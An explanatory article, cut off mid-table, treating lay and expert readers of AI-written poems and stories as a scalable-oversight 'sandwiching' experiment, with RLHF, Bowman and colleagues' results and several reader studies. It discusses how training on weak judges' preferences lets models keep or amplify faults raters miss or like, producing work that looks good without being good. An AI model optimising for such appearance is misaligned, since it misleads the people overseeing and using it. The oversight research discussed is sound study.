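# Lay and expert readers of AI-written fiction as a test of supervision by weaker judges

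## What a sandwiching experiment is, and how readers of fiction fit it

Researchers have tested poems and short stories written by language models on two kinds of reader. Lay readers have no professional training in writing, editing or criticism, and researchers usually recruit them online. Expert readers have that training or professional standing, and include graduates of creative writing programmes, editors, agents and critics. In blind tests, where readers aren't told which text is AI-written, lay readers often fail to spot the AI text and often prefer it. Experts have found recurring faults in similar texts.

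The disagreement bears on AI safety because companies train their models partly on human judgements. Faults that the judges miss stay in the model, and faults that they happen to like become more common. With fiction, a company can still hire somebody who would notice, but this stops working once a model outdoes everyone available to check it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose supervisors cannot reliably judge their work unaided. In one of its experimental designs, called sandwiching, people who know less than the model supervise it, and experts who know more than the model check the result. Readers of fiction fit this design rather well, although one large part of it is missing.

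### How human judgements train a model

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages of preference training, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. Next they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the fine-tuned model. People compare answers in the second stage because that is much easier than writing an ideal one.

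The usual formula for that middle stage, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being picked, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, which is why missed faults matter. Suppose a story ends by explaining its own moral and the raters don't notice. They pick it about as often as they would pick the same story without the explanation, so the difference is close to zero and nothing in training removes the fault. If the raters like having the moral explained, the difference becomes positive and training produces more explained morals. The penalty for straying slows good and bad changes alike.

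Combining raters' votes can also hide expert dissent. Liu and colleagues call human feedback noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common simplification that each answer has a fixed probability of winning and disagreement among raters is noise around it. Under that assumption, if an editor objects to a story's ending and is outvoted by twenty lay raters, the editor's objection is treated as noise.

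### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise supervising "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that already exceed some people at some things. Those people could be ordinary, such as workers on an online task platform. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of medical text and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on a forum, but by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. The difficulty was in extracting the model's medical knowledge and telling whether all of it had been extracted.

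Cotra wanted what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no automatic score, and she gave story-writing as one example. The board game Go was a poor candidate because a program can learn from wins and losses without any human opinion.

She suggested sandwiching as a next step. Researchers first fine-tune a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts. Then they look for a way for less capable people to get the model to perform as well without those experts' help. People who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who know only French might supervise a model that translates between French and English. They would need aids, such as a second model that explains technical terms or a way of dividing the problem among many workers. This would make little sense for a business, because it means deliberately turning away the best available judges.

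Researchers run sandwiching experiments because aids that bring novices of differing ability up to expert level in several fields may keep working once the model has surpassed the experts too. This is not guaranteed, and Cotra offered it as a working assumption. Another alignment researcher objected early on that projects which measure success by human feedback alone will yield outputs that look good to people without being good. The same critic thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal, because the experts at the end can catch that failure, but saw an 80 per cent chance that nobody would solve the problem across many fields without major conceptual progress.

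### The first test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it or to check the model's work. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts have everything they need to judge the outcome.

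The non-experts may question, prompt or train the model however they like, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical case, they can't consult a clinician or a medical textbook. They keep working until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision, and the researchers can revise the method and repeat the experiment. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check the results when a model surpasses all experts.

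Bowman and colleagues also define "misaligned" in practical terms. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

Their own experiment was a simpler version. Participants could talk to the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. Their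 accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people using the model scored higher than people alone or the model alone, but lower than experts. The samples were small, and Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each task who had done far better unaided than the rest (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY), because they didn't consider such people true non-experts. The exclusion is defensible, but it means they drew the line between weak and strong judges after seeing the scores. Participants also learned the correct answer after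 each question, and supervisors of a superhuman model will not have that feedback.

Two details matter more for fiction than the headline figures. First, the model's help raised people's confidence along with their accuracy, sometimes too far. On MMLU, when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they could not check them. Second, participants on QuALITY found the model useful for facts in a story but much less useful for interpretation, the task closest to literary judgement. When asked about a story's message, the model tended to invent things or rely on weak hints.

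Later work often keeps the design but replaces the people with language models. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a way for non-experts to produce professional website specifications by answering a series of small multiple-choice questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the specification, the share of requirements met was 0.55 with this method and 0.36 with free conversation. In the main test, one language model played the non-expert users and another did the grading, with smaller checks on real people. Results with real people vary. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, compares the gains Bowman and colleagues found with other research on human-AI teams, in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented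 case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Readers of fiction in the three roles

In a sandwiching experiment on fiction, lay readers are the weaker judges, and their verdict would steer the model. The model's ability is between theirs and that of professional writers and editors, the stronger judges, who check the result.

The closest match is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which examined whether AI imitations could compete with authors' own books, a question in copyright law, not oversight. Trained writers and AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 writers from leading American creative writing (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated lay readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. *Can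 Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a related comparison with 28 expert and 131 lay judges.

These studies are natural experiments in a loose sense, since nobody designed them as sandwiching experiments but they have most of the layers. They also use real experts, whom Bowman and colleagues gave up for convenience, to judge work for which an answer key would be no use.

The fiction studies lack the supervision step. In a sandwiching experiment, the weaker judges change the model or work with it, and the experts assess the result. The lay readers in the fiction studies picked a passage and gave their reasons, and no model changed as a result. They also had no help, such as an assistant to question or a list of faults to look for. In the table above, the studies fill the rows for people alone and for experts, but not the rows in between, where people work with the model. They can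 therefore show how far apart lay readers and experts start. Other experiments are needed to find out what a model becomes under lay supervision, or whether aids bring lay readers closer to the experts.

An early follow-up to Cotra's proposal listed four requirements for a good sandwiching experiment, and one using fiction would meet some of them better than others.

A sandwiching project needs a final measure that researchers can trust. The follow-up's example was answering questions about a long document, with supervisors who each saw only a snippet of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers can check those answers by having someone read the whole document. Fiction has no such document, so the best measure available is the expert verdict, which may reflect the taste of a profession as well as real faults. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the expert judges were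 the same people who had written the human passages. They judged their peers' work but never their own.

The model must also be able to outdo the people who supervise it. In fiction it probably can, since few lay readers could write a polished passage in the manner of a Nobel laureate, though the studies did not test this. The lay group is not uniformly weak, since all 516 had college degrees and nobody excluded the unusually good readers, whereas Bowman and colleagues excluded their two high scorers.

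A sandwiching experiment also needs headroom, meaning that ordinary training on the weaker judges' feedback falls short because it trains the model toward the wrong goal, not because the model is incapable. Fiction fits this condition well. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI passages after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned one of the same models, GPT-4o, on an author's complete works. By Bowman and colleagues' definition, the prompted model therefore looks capable but misaligned. The evidence is ambiguous, because the model may have learned something new from the books as well as drawing on abilities it already had.

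The last requirement is a natural plan for doing better. Fine-tuning on novels doesn't qualify, because published books are written material from experts, which the rules of sandwiching forbid. A lay supervisor who trains a model on an acclaimed author's collected works is relying on the judgement of the author, the editor and the publisher. This may be an excellent way to get better prose, but it isn't practice for the situation sandwiching is meant to simulate, in which no expert work is available.

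### How the studies count preferences

The reader studies report their results in a few statistical terms, and one of them is easy to misread.

A pairwise judgement is a choice between two texts shown side by side. If 20 readers each compare the same human passage and AI passage, they make 20 pairwise judgements. The AI passage's win rate is the share of those judgements in which readers chose it, so if 12 readers chose it, its win rate is 60 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that neither text had an advantage.

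A win rate can also be expressed as odds. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for doctors, defines odds as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. With a 60 per cent win rate, the odds of choosing the AI text are 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human text are 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds for the AI text by the odds for the human text, which gives 2.25 in this example. Values above 1 favour the AI text, and values below 1 favour the human text.

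When readers choose between two texts, this odds ratio is the square of the plain odds of choosing one over the other, so it grows much faster than the preference itself. One comparison in the study has an odds ratio of 1.87. Readers in that comparison chose the AI text 58 per cent of the time, or about 1.4 times as often as the human one, so reading the odds ratio as "almost twice as often" would overstate their preference. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns of the same mistake in medicine. In its example, people who received a subsidy for malaria tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, while the odds ratio was 2.7.

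| Win rate of the AI text | Odds of choosing it | Odds ratio as Chakrabarty and colleagues compute it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 |

The conversion is only approximate where Chakrabarty and colleagues pool several AI models into one odds ratio. Other researchers may set up the calculation differently, so win rates are safer to compare between studies.

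Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree with one another beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the agreement observed and $\bar{P}_e$ the agreement to expect from chance. Say three readers judge ten pairs of passages. On six pairs all three agree, and on four they split two to one. In a two-to-one split only one of the three possible pairings of readers agrees, so each split counts as one third. Observed agreement is therefore (6 + 4/3) divided by 10, or 0.73. If the readers chose AI and human passages equally often overall, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.23 divided by 0.5, about 0.47. Complete agreement would give 1, and three people tossing coins would average about 0.

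A low kappa is compatible with a clear preference. If a thousand readers each picked the AI passage at random 60 per cent of the time, whatever the passages were like, any two of them would agree no more often than chance predicts. Kappa would be about zero, but the AI text would still be chosen in 60 per cent of the judgements. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the AI text about 0.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), because the fit requires only an overall preference, not agreement between readers beyond chance.

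## Experiments in which only lay readers judged

Most experiments on AI-written poems and stories involve no expert readers. Researchers show lay readers some texts by people and some by a model, and ask them to guess the author, give a rating or pick a favourite. In sandwiching terms, these experiments measure only the weaker judges. They can show whether lay readers spot AI writing and whether they like it. On both points the results have moved in the AI's favour over a few years, though several of the comparisons are less fair than the headlines about them suggest.

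### Ten poets and their imitations

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh ran the best-known of these experiments and published it as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer and William Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still alive. They skipped each poet's ten most popular poems and anything of 30 lines or more. For the AI poems, they asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in late 2022, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each poet, without requesting changes. The results therefore apply to unedited output from a 2022–23 model, several generations older than those of 2026.

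In the guessing experiment, 1,634 Americans each read ten poems linked to one named poet, five by the poet and five AI imitations, and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 16,340 guesses, luck would rarely move the figure by even one point, so the shortfall is real. Readers therefore judged the AI poems to be human about 7 percentage points more often than they did the human poems. The five poems that readers least often judged to be human were all written by people.

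Fleiss' kappa was 0.005, so readers agreed with one another barely more than random guessers would, but still too much for chance alone to explain. Porter and Machery conclude that readers mostly guessed but also shared a few mistaken rules of thumb. One of these may have been to treat rhyme as a sign of a human author, since readers leaned slightly towards "human" when a poem rhymed throughout. In fact, 89 per cent of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with only 40 per cent of the human ones. A reader who called every fully rhymed poem AI and every other poem human would have scored about 75 per cent.

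People who felt surer of an answer were slightly more likely to be wrong. Liking poetry, reading it often, knowing the poet or having taken a poetry course did not help. Readers who had seen some of the poems before did a little better, with odds of a correct answer about 6 per cent higher.

For the rating experiment, Porter and Machery recruited another 696 people and gave them all the same ten poems, one for each poet. Five of the poems were real and five were imitations. Participants scored every poem on 14 qualities, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers told one group that human poets had written all ten, told another that AI had, and told the third nothing about authorship. They had predicted that the true author would not affect the scores.

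The AI poems scored about one point higher than the human poems for overall quality on the seven-point scale, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.67. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.67 means that a randomly chosen rating of an AI poem is higher than one of a human poem about 68 per cent of the time, so it can be roughly compared with a win rate. The gap was largest for rhythm, with a *d* of 0.85. The AI poems had a significant lead on every quality except originality.

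Each of the five AI poems also had a higher average rating for overall quality than any of the five human poems. If authorship made no difference, the chance of the AI poems taking all of the top five places would be 1 in 252.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they understood them. The imitation of Plath is plainly about sadness, and the imitation of Byron about a beautiful, sad woman. T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the human poems, satirizes a newspaper that no longer exists and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When people in the guessing experiment explained their answers, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* quotes one participant who complained in capital letters that Eliot's lines made no sense and could not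 have come from anyone with feelings.

On this account, readers expect to like human poems better, so when they like the easy poem, they conclude that a person wrote it. Porter and Machery checked this with the group they had told nothing. Those readers too were more likely to call an AI poem human, but the AI poems lost this advantage once the researchers controlled for each reader's ratings of a poem's emotion, form, atmosphere and creativity. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reader who decides early that a poem is human may also rate it more generously.

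*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* adds some support from an experiment with pairs of texts. Participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30 per cent of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Those who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption.

### What had changed since the earlier poetry studies

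Experiments with older models had produced different results. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) used poems by GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3.5. Readers could not tell the model's poems from human ones when a person had picked the best of them, but they could when the researchers took the poems at random. Readers also rated the AI poems lower, whether or not they knew an AI had written them.

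Hitsuwari and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human haiku, and their results lie somewhere in between. Readers gave their highest ratings to AI haiku produced with human help, and rated unassisted AI haiku about the same as human haiku. Readers showed no clear preference for unassisted AI poems in either study, and Porter and Machery attribute the change to better models. That is probably the main reason, but the studies also used different poems and different readers. Haiku, for example, leave little room for the obscurity that put readers off Eliot.

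Picking the best of a model's poems is a small act of supervision. GPT-2's poems passed as human only after someone had picked the best ones, while GPT-3.5's passed without that selection, at least with lay readers like these.

### Davis's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), he calls the fifty imitations staggeringly banal and finds hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. He sees almost nothing of the poets' styles apart from Shakespeare's sonnet form. The imitations remind him of the work of a talentless poet who has read a one-sentence summary of each writer but none of their poems.

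Davis's most useful point is about form. He sets aside one of the fifty AI poems because it is the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Of the other 49, 42 consist of four-line stanzas, and all but two have a plain alternating beat. Nearly all rhyme either AABB (neighbouring lines) or ABAB (alternate lines). Their vocabulary is easier than that of the real poems, and they contain no literary or historical allusions.

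From this he built a simple rule that labels a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and human otherwise. The rule is right for about 88 per cent of the AI poems and about 88 per cent of the human ones. The six human poems it gets wrong are the five Shakespeare sonnets and one poem by Allen Ginsberg.

Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its measured accuracy. He also tried it on the 702 poems in an Oxford anthology, and it correctly classified 85 per cent of them as human-written. Because the anthology has no AI poems, this test doesn't show how many new ones the rule would catch. Telling a model to write free verse would easily defeat the rule.

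Even with that reservation, "indistinguishable" is the wrong word for these poems. The two sets differ in ways that anyone could learn to see in a few minutes, but the readers either didn't see them or drew the wrong conclusion. Davis expects that people would have scored very high after seeing five labelled examples of each kind. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, feedback also improved detection, though only partly. This is mildly encouraging for supervision, because a few labelled examples are easy to provide, but learning to recognise ChatGPT's stanzas would not teach anyone to judge whether the poems are good.

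Davis also objects to the choice of poets. He says that none of them, except possibly Chaucer, wrote for mass appeal, and he suspects that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. Two details of the experiment strengthen this objection. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the guessing experiment were in the original Middle English, which must account for some of the complaints about poems that made no sense. And the ten poems in the rating experiment included only one text per poet, either real or imitated, so readers compared Eliot's satire with an imitation of Byron, for example, rather than with an imitation of Eliot. Some of the one-point gap may therefore reflect which five poets were represented by real poems.

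Davis agrees with Porter and Machery about the reason for the preference. He thinks that choosing the cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable, but that Whitman's real poem is better in a nearly objective sense. He compares the study to an experiment in which students judged poems without knowing who wrote them, which the critic I. A. Richards described in a 1929 book.

### Short stories

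Lay readers might have judged human writers more favorably in prose than in verse, since most adults have more practice with stories. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026), both at Villanova University, compared three short stories from established literary journals with three similar ones they had generated with ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express, they used ChatGPT 4.0, and each story took about five minutes to read. Their three experiments included 2,587 Americans.

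In the first experiment, 1,682 people each read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing they found it. Sears and Weisberg told half of them that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, which was untrue for many readers. According to *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for how engaging they were, and believing that a person had written the story added about 3 per cent. AI stories that readers believed to be human received the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In the researchers' words, "People actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse."

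The other 905 people took part in two guessing experiments. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of them read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick out the human author. In the first experiment 39.4 per cent chose correctly, and in the second, which Sears and Weisberg ran some months later, 52 per cent did.

Sears and Weisberg conclude that there is no general evidence that people could tell the stories apart. That is fair for the two experiments together, but the score of 39.4 per cent in one of them is oddly low. If about half of the 905 participants took part in that experiment, random guessing would have given a score between 45 and 55 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. Those readers probably noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the poetry readers had. People who relied on the language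 or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong, as Porter and Machery's explanation would predict. With so few stories, however, one misleading pair could also have lowered the score.

Participants with more experience of AI tools guessed more accurately, but those with expertise in fiction did not. Il Foglio quotes Weisberg as saying that people who claimed a literary background were less accurate. Both measures were self-reports, so "expertise" here means that participants, who were recruited online, considered themselves knowledgeable about literature. The result makes sense if spotting AI text depends mainly on knowing how chatbots tend to write, which people learn from using them rather than from reading novels.

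Sears and Weisberg suggest that the AI stories appealed because they were more fluent, easier to follow and more upbeat. They also point to regression to the mean, since a model trained on vast amounts of text smooths out individual writers' quirks. Weisberg discussed the study on American public radio on 2 December 2026, in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

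In 2024 Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu showed readers human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories. They report in Down To Earth that more than 2,000 readers took part and generally found the human stories more absorbing. The AI stories had longer sentences and paragraphs, and the human ones varied more in style. Chu concluded, in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, that AI writes logically and coherently but is weaker than people at writing engaging stories. This contradicts Sears and Weisberg's result on almost the same measure. But the two studies used different stories, and only a few each, so a livelier or duller human story could easily have reversed the result.

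Readers also favoured the AI in a less formal test of fantasy fiction. The novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate them and guess which were which. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted, could not reliably tell the difference, and rated the AI stories higher on average. Visitors to a fantasy novelist's blog presumably read a lot of fantasy, so unfamiliarity with the genre is unlikely to explain their votes.

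### The New York Times quiz

The largest test by far was a quiz by the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, which the *New York Times* published in March 2026. According to FlowingData, it asked readers which of two passages read better. About 86,000 people took it, and the AI text had a win rate of 54 per cent. Under the calculation that Chakrabarty and colleagues use, that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4.

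The quiz had five pairs of short passages from different kinds of writing, including literary fiction, fantasy and popular science. The human passages came from admired published work, among them Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian* and a piece by Carl Sagan. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the AI passages, each on the same theme as the human passage it was paired with.

This arrangement favours the AI in at least one way, because a model asked for a paragraph writes one that is complete in itself. A paragraph cut from a novel has lost the scene that led up to it, and one cut from an essay may look like bare assertion without the argument that preceded it. FlowingData similarly argues that isolated passages require no sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. Ben Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, objects to the use of Porter and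 Machery's study, which the quiz cites, arguing that poetry can be very short and need not hold a narrative together, and that literary poetry is harder to enjoy at first sight than most prose.

Readers who preferred the human passages in the quiz were also told that human writing often includes clunky phrases, such as McCarthy's "As well ask men what they think of stone." Some people who took the quiz thought this was its strongest sentence. Roose and Thompson apparently considered it a flaw, and the 54 per cent figure doesn't show who is right.

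The number of readers is impressive, but the number of texts is tiny, and the other experiments have the same weakness:

| Experiment | Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, guessing | 1,634 | 50 human, 50 AI | 46.6% correct |
| Porter and Machery, rating | 696 | 5 human, 5 AI | AI higher, *d* = 0.67 |
| Sears and Weisberg, rating | 1,682 | 3 human, 3 AI | AI 6% higher for quality |
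| Lawrence's blog test | 964 | 8 in all | AI higher on average |
| New York Times quiz | about 86,000 | 5 human, 5 AI | AI chosen 54% of the time |

Adding readers makes the result for these particular texts more precise, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other stories or poems. If McCarthy's passage had been different, the figure of 54 per cent might have been 50 or 58, however many readers took part. Porter and Machery partly allowed for their choice of poems by using a statistical model that treats them as a sample from a larger population. Under that model, the AI poems were still clearly ahead on 9 of the 14 qualities, and the evidence was weaker on another 4.

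In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment". He argues that people who know one passage is by an AI want to prefer the human one, so they guess which passage that is, often wrongly, and choose it. On this view, the quiz measures how well people identify AI writing rather than which writing they prefer.

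Porter and Machery's readers guessed wrong 53.4 per cent of the time. If the quiz's readers were about as bad at guessing and always chose the passage they thought was human, the AI would win about 53 or 54 per cent of the time, even if nobody preferred its prose. The close match with the quiz's result may be a coincidence, since the texts were quite different. But when readers know what the test is about, a 54 per cent win rate is weak evidence that they prefer the AI's prose.

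### How a label changes the rating

Read's argument depends on the well-supported finding that people rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the most thorough experiments of this kind. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes their 16 experiments with 27,491 participants over about two years. They varied the point of view, emotional tone and form, and tried stories about aliens, animals and robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its logic and coherence. They had people read beforehand about AI's impressive abilities, and they gave the software a name and a gender. Nothing they tried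 reliably reduced the penalty readers gave to text they were told AI had written. Readers were as harsh when told that a person had written the story with AI as a tool as when told that AI had written it alone.

The best explanation they found was that readers regarded a text as less authentic once they believed that AI was involved. Berg, in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, says that people enjoy such work less "even when the content is identical". The later experiments found no consistent evidence that the penalty fell mainly on poems in the first person, where an AI seems to be claiming experiences it never had. An early preprint from the project, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had suggested this pattern.

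Other researchers have found the penalty for an AI label in mixed sets of human and AI texts. Chu and Liu's readers disliked stories labelled as AI, whether a human or an AI had written them. In Porter and Machery's rating experiment, people told that AI had written the poems rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than people told that humans had written them (*d* of about 0.5).

The penalty also depends on what readers think they are comparing. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) reports that when readers saw who had written each short synopsis, they marked the AI ones down and rated the human ones about as before. When the researchers told readers that all the synopses were by AI, although half were by people, some of the bias turned into approval, perhaps because readers were surprised that a machine could write so well.

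Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They gave 254 people a vignette of about 200 words labelled as human, labelled as AI or without any author. The labels made little difference to ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or to whether people would recommend the piece. But with around 85 people in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. People who thought more effort had gone into the story enjoyed it more, even when they believed an AI had written it.

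These results can be used to estimate how much of the preference for AI text Read's argument explains. Readers whom Porter and Machery told nothing about authorship called AI poems human roughly 11 percentage points more often than they did poems by people. If believing that a poem is human raises its rating by 0.81 points, that difference would raise the AI poems' average by about 0.09 points. The actual gap was 1.05 points. A reader's own guess may matter more than a researcher's label, but it would have to matter more than ten times as much to explain the gap. Porter and Machery told the other two groups that all ten poems had the same kind of author, so those readers had no reason to favour one poem over another on that ground.

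Sears and Weisberg's rating experiment supports the same conclusion. Each reader rated one story with a stated author, and the AI stories still got higher ratings. So Read may well be right about the newspaper quiz, where the preference was small and readers knew they were comparing a person with a machine. But in the rating experiments, people mostly just liked the AI texts better.

The label matters less in preference training, where raters usually know that both answers they are comparing came from a model, so any penalty for AI authorship applies to both. Their liking for fluent, easy text still affects the comparison if one answer has more of these qualities. Read points out that a side-by-side quiz closely resembles this stage of training, so chatbots were designed to do well in it. ChatGPT's good results with lay readers may partly reflect earlier training on the choices of similar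 people.

### What lay ratings leave open

A high rating from lay readers can mean that a story is good, that it has faults the readers missed, or that it has faults they enjoyed. Asking them for reasons helps only a little, because people can explain only what they noticed. Porter and Machery's 144 comments about poems that made no sense show what bothered readers in the human poems, but a reader who mistook a stale image for a fresh one could not have reported the mistake. Professional writers and editors name recurring faults in AI fiction, but they did not judge the work in these experiments.

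Asking participants about their experience with poetry is a poor substitute for recruiting experts. About 90 per cent of the people in Porter and Machery's guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. With so few serious readers, it is hardly surprising that experience made no measurable difference, and the result is almost no evidence about poets or poetry editors. The experiment also tested whether people could guess the author, and someone who is very bad at recognising ChatGPT's poems might still be an excellent judge of a poem.

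Experts did influence these experiments through the choice of human texts. Editors had accepted the stories in Sears and Weisberg's study for literary journals, and generations of critics and teachers had kept most of Porter and Machery's poets in print. Lay readers therefore rated work that experts had already approved below text that no expert had selected. The editors never saw the three AI stories and might have rejected them all or accepted one, so these results don't show that experts and lay readers disagree.

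Davis read both sets of poems and reached the opposite verdict from the lay readers. But he is a computer scientist, and he knew which poems were ChatGPT's. In 16 experiments, the same words scored lower under an AI label, so a harsh judgement from someone who knows which text is AI-written can't be taken at face value, even if it is well argued. To compare the groups fairly, researchers have to give experts and lay readers the same passages without naming the authors.

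## What professional writers and editors find wrong with AI fiction

In another group of experiments, all the judges are experts. They record what they think is wrong with each story by answering detailed questions about it or correcting it phrase by phrase. The best-known of these experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Some of the faults the experts found seem to have faded since then, but newer models apparently still tend to explain too much and resolve everything too early.

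### Fourteen questions about a short story

People who take the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking do tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. Examiners look at how many ideas they produce (fluency) and how varied (flexibility), unusual (originality) and detailed (elaboration) those ideas are. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted these four criteria to finished stories. They asked eight people who write, teach or study creative writing what they would look for under each criterion, and condensed their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no questions.

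They then chose 12 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words from the *New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each story to a one-sentence plot, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story from that sentence. This produced 12 sets of four stories, one written by a human and three by AI.

Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. Three of them read each set, in shuffled order and without authors' names, and answered all 14 questions about every story. The researchers did not tell them how many stories were by people. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers and, in the last column, Fleiss' kappa, which measures the experts' agreement.

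| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | | |
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22 | 33 | 56 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Is the pacing balanced? | 8 | 53 | 61 | 94 | 0.39 |
| Are scene and summary in balance? | 8 | 50 | 58 | 92 | 0.27 |
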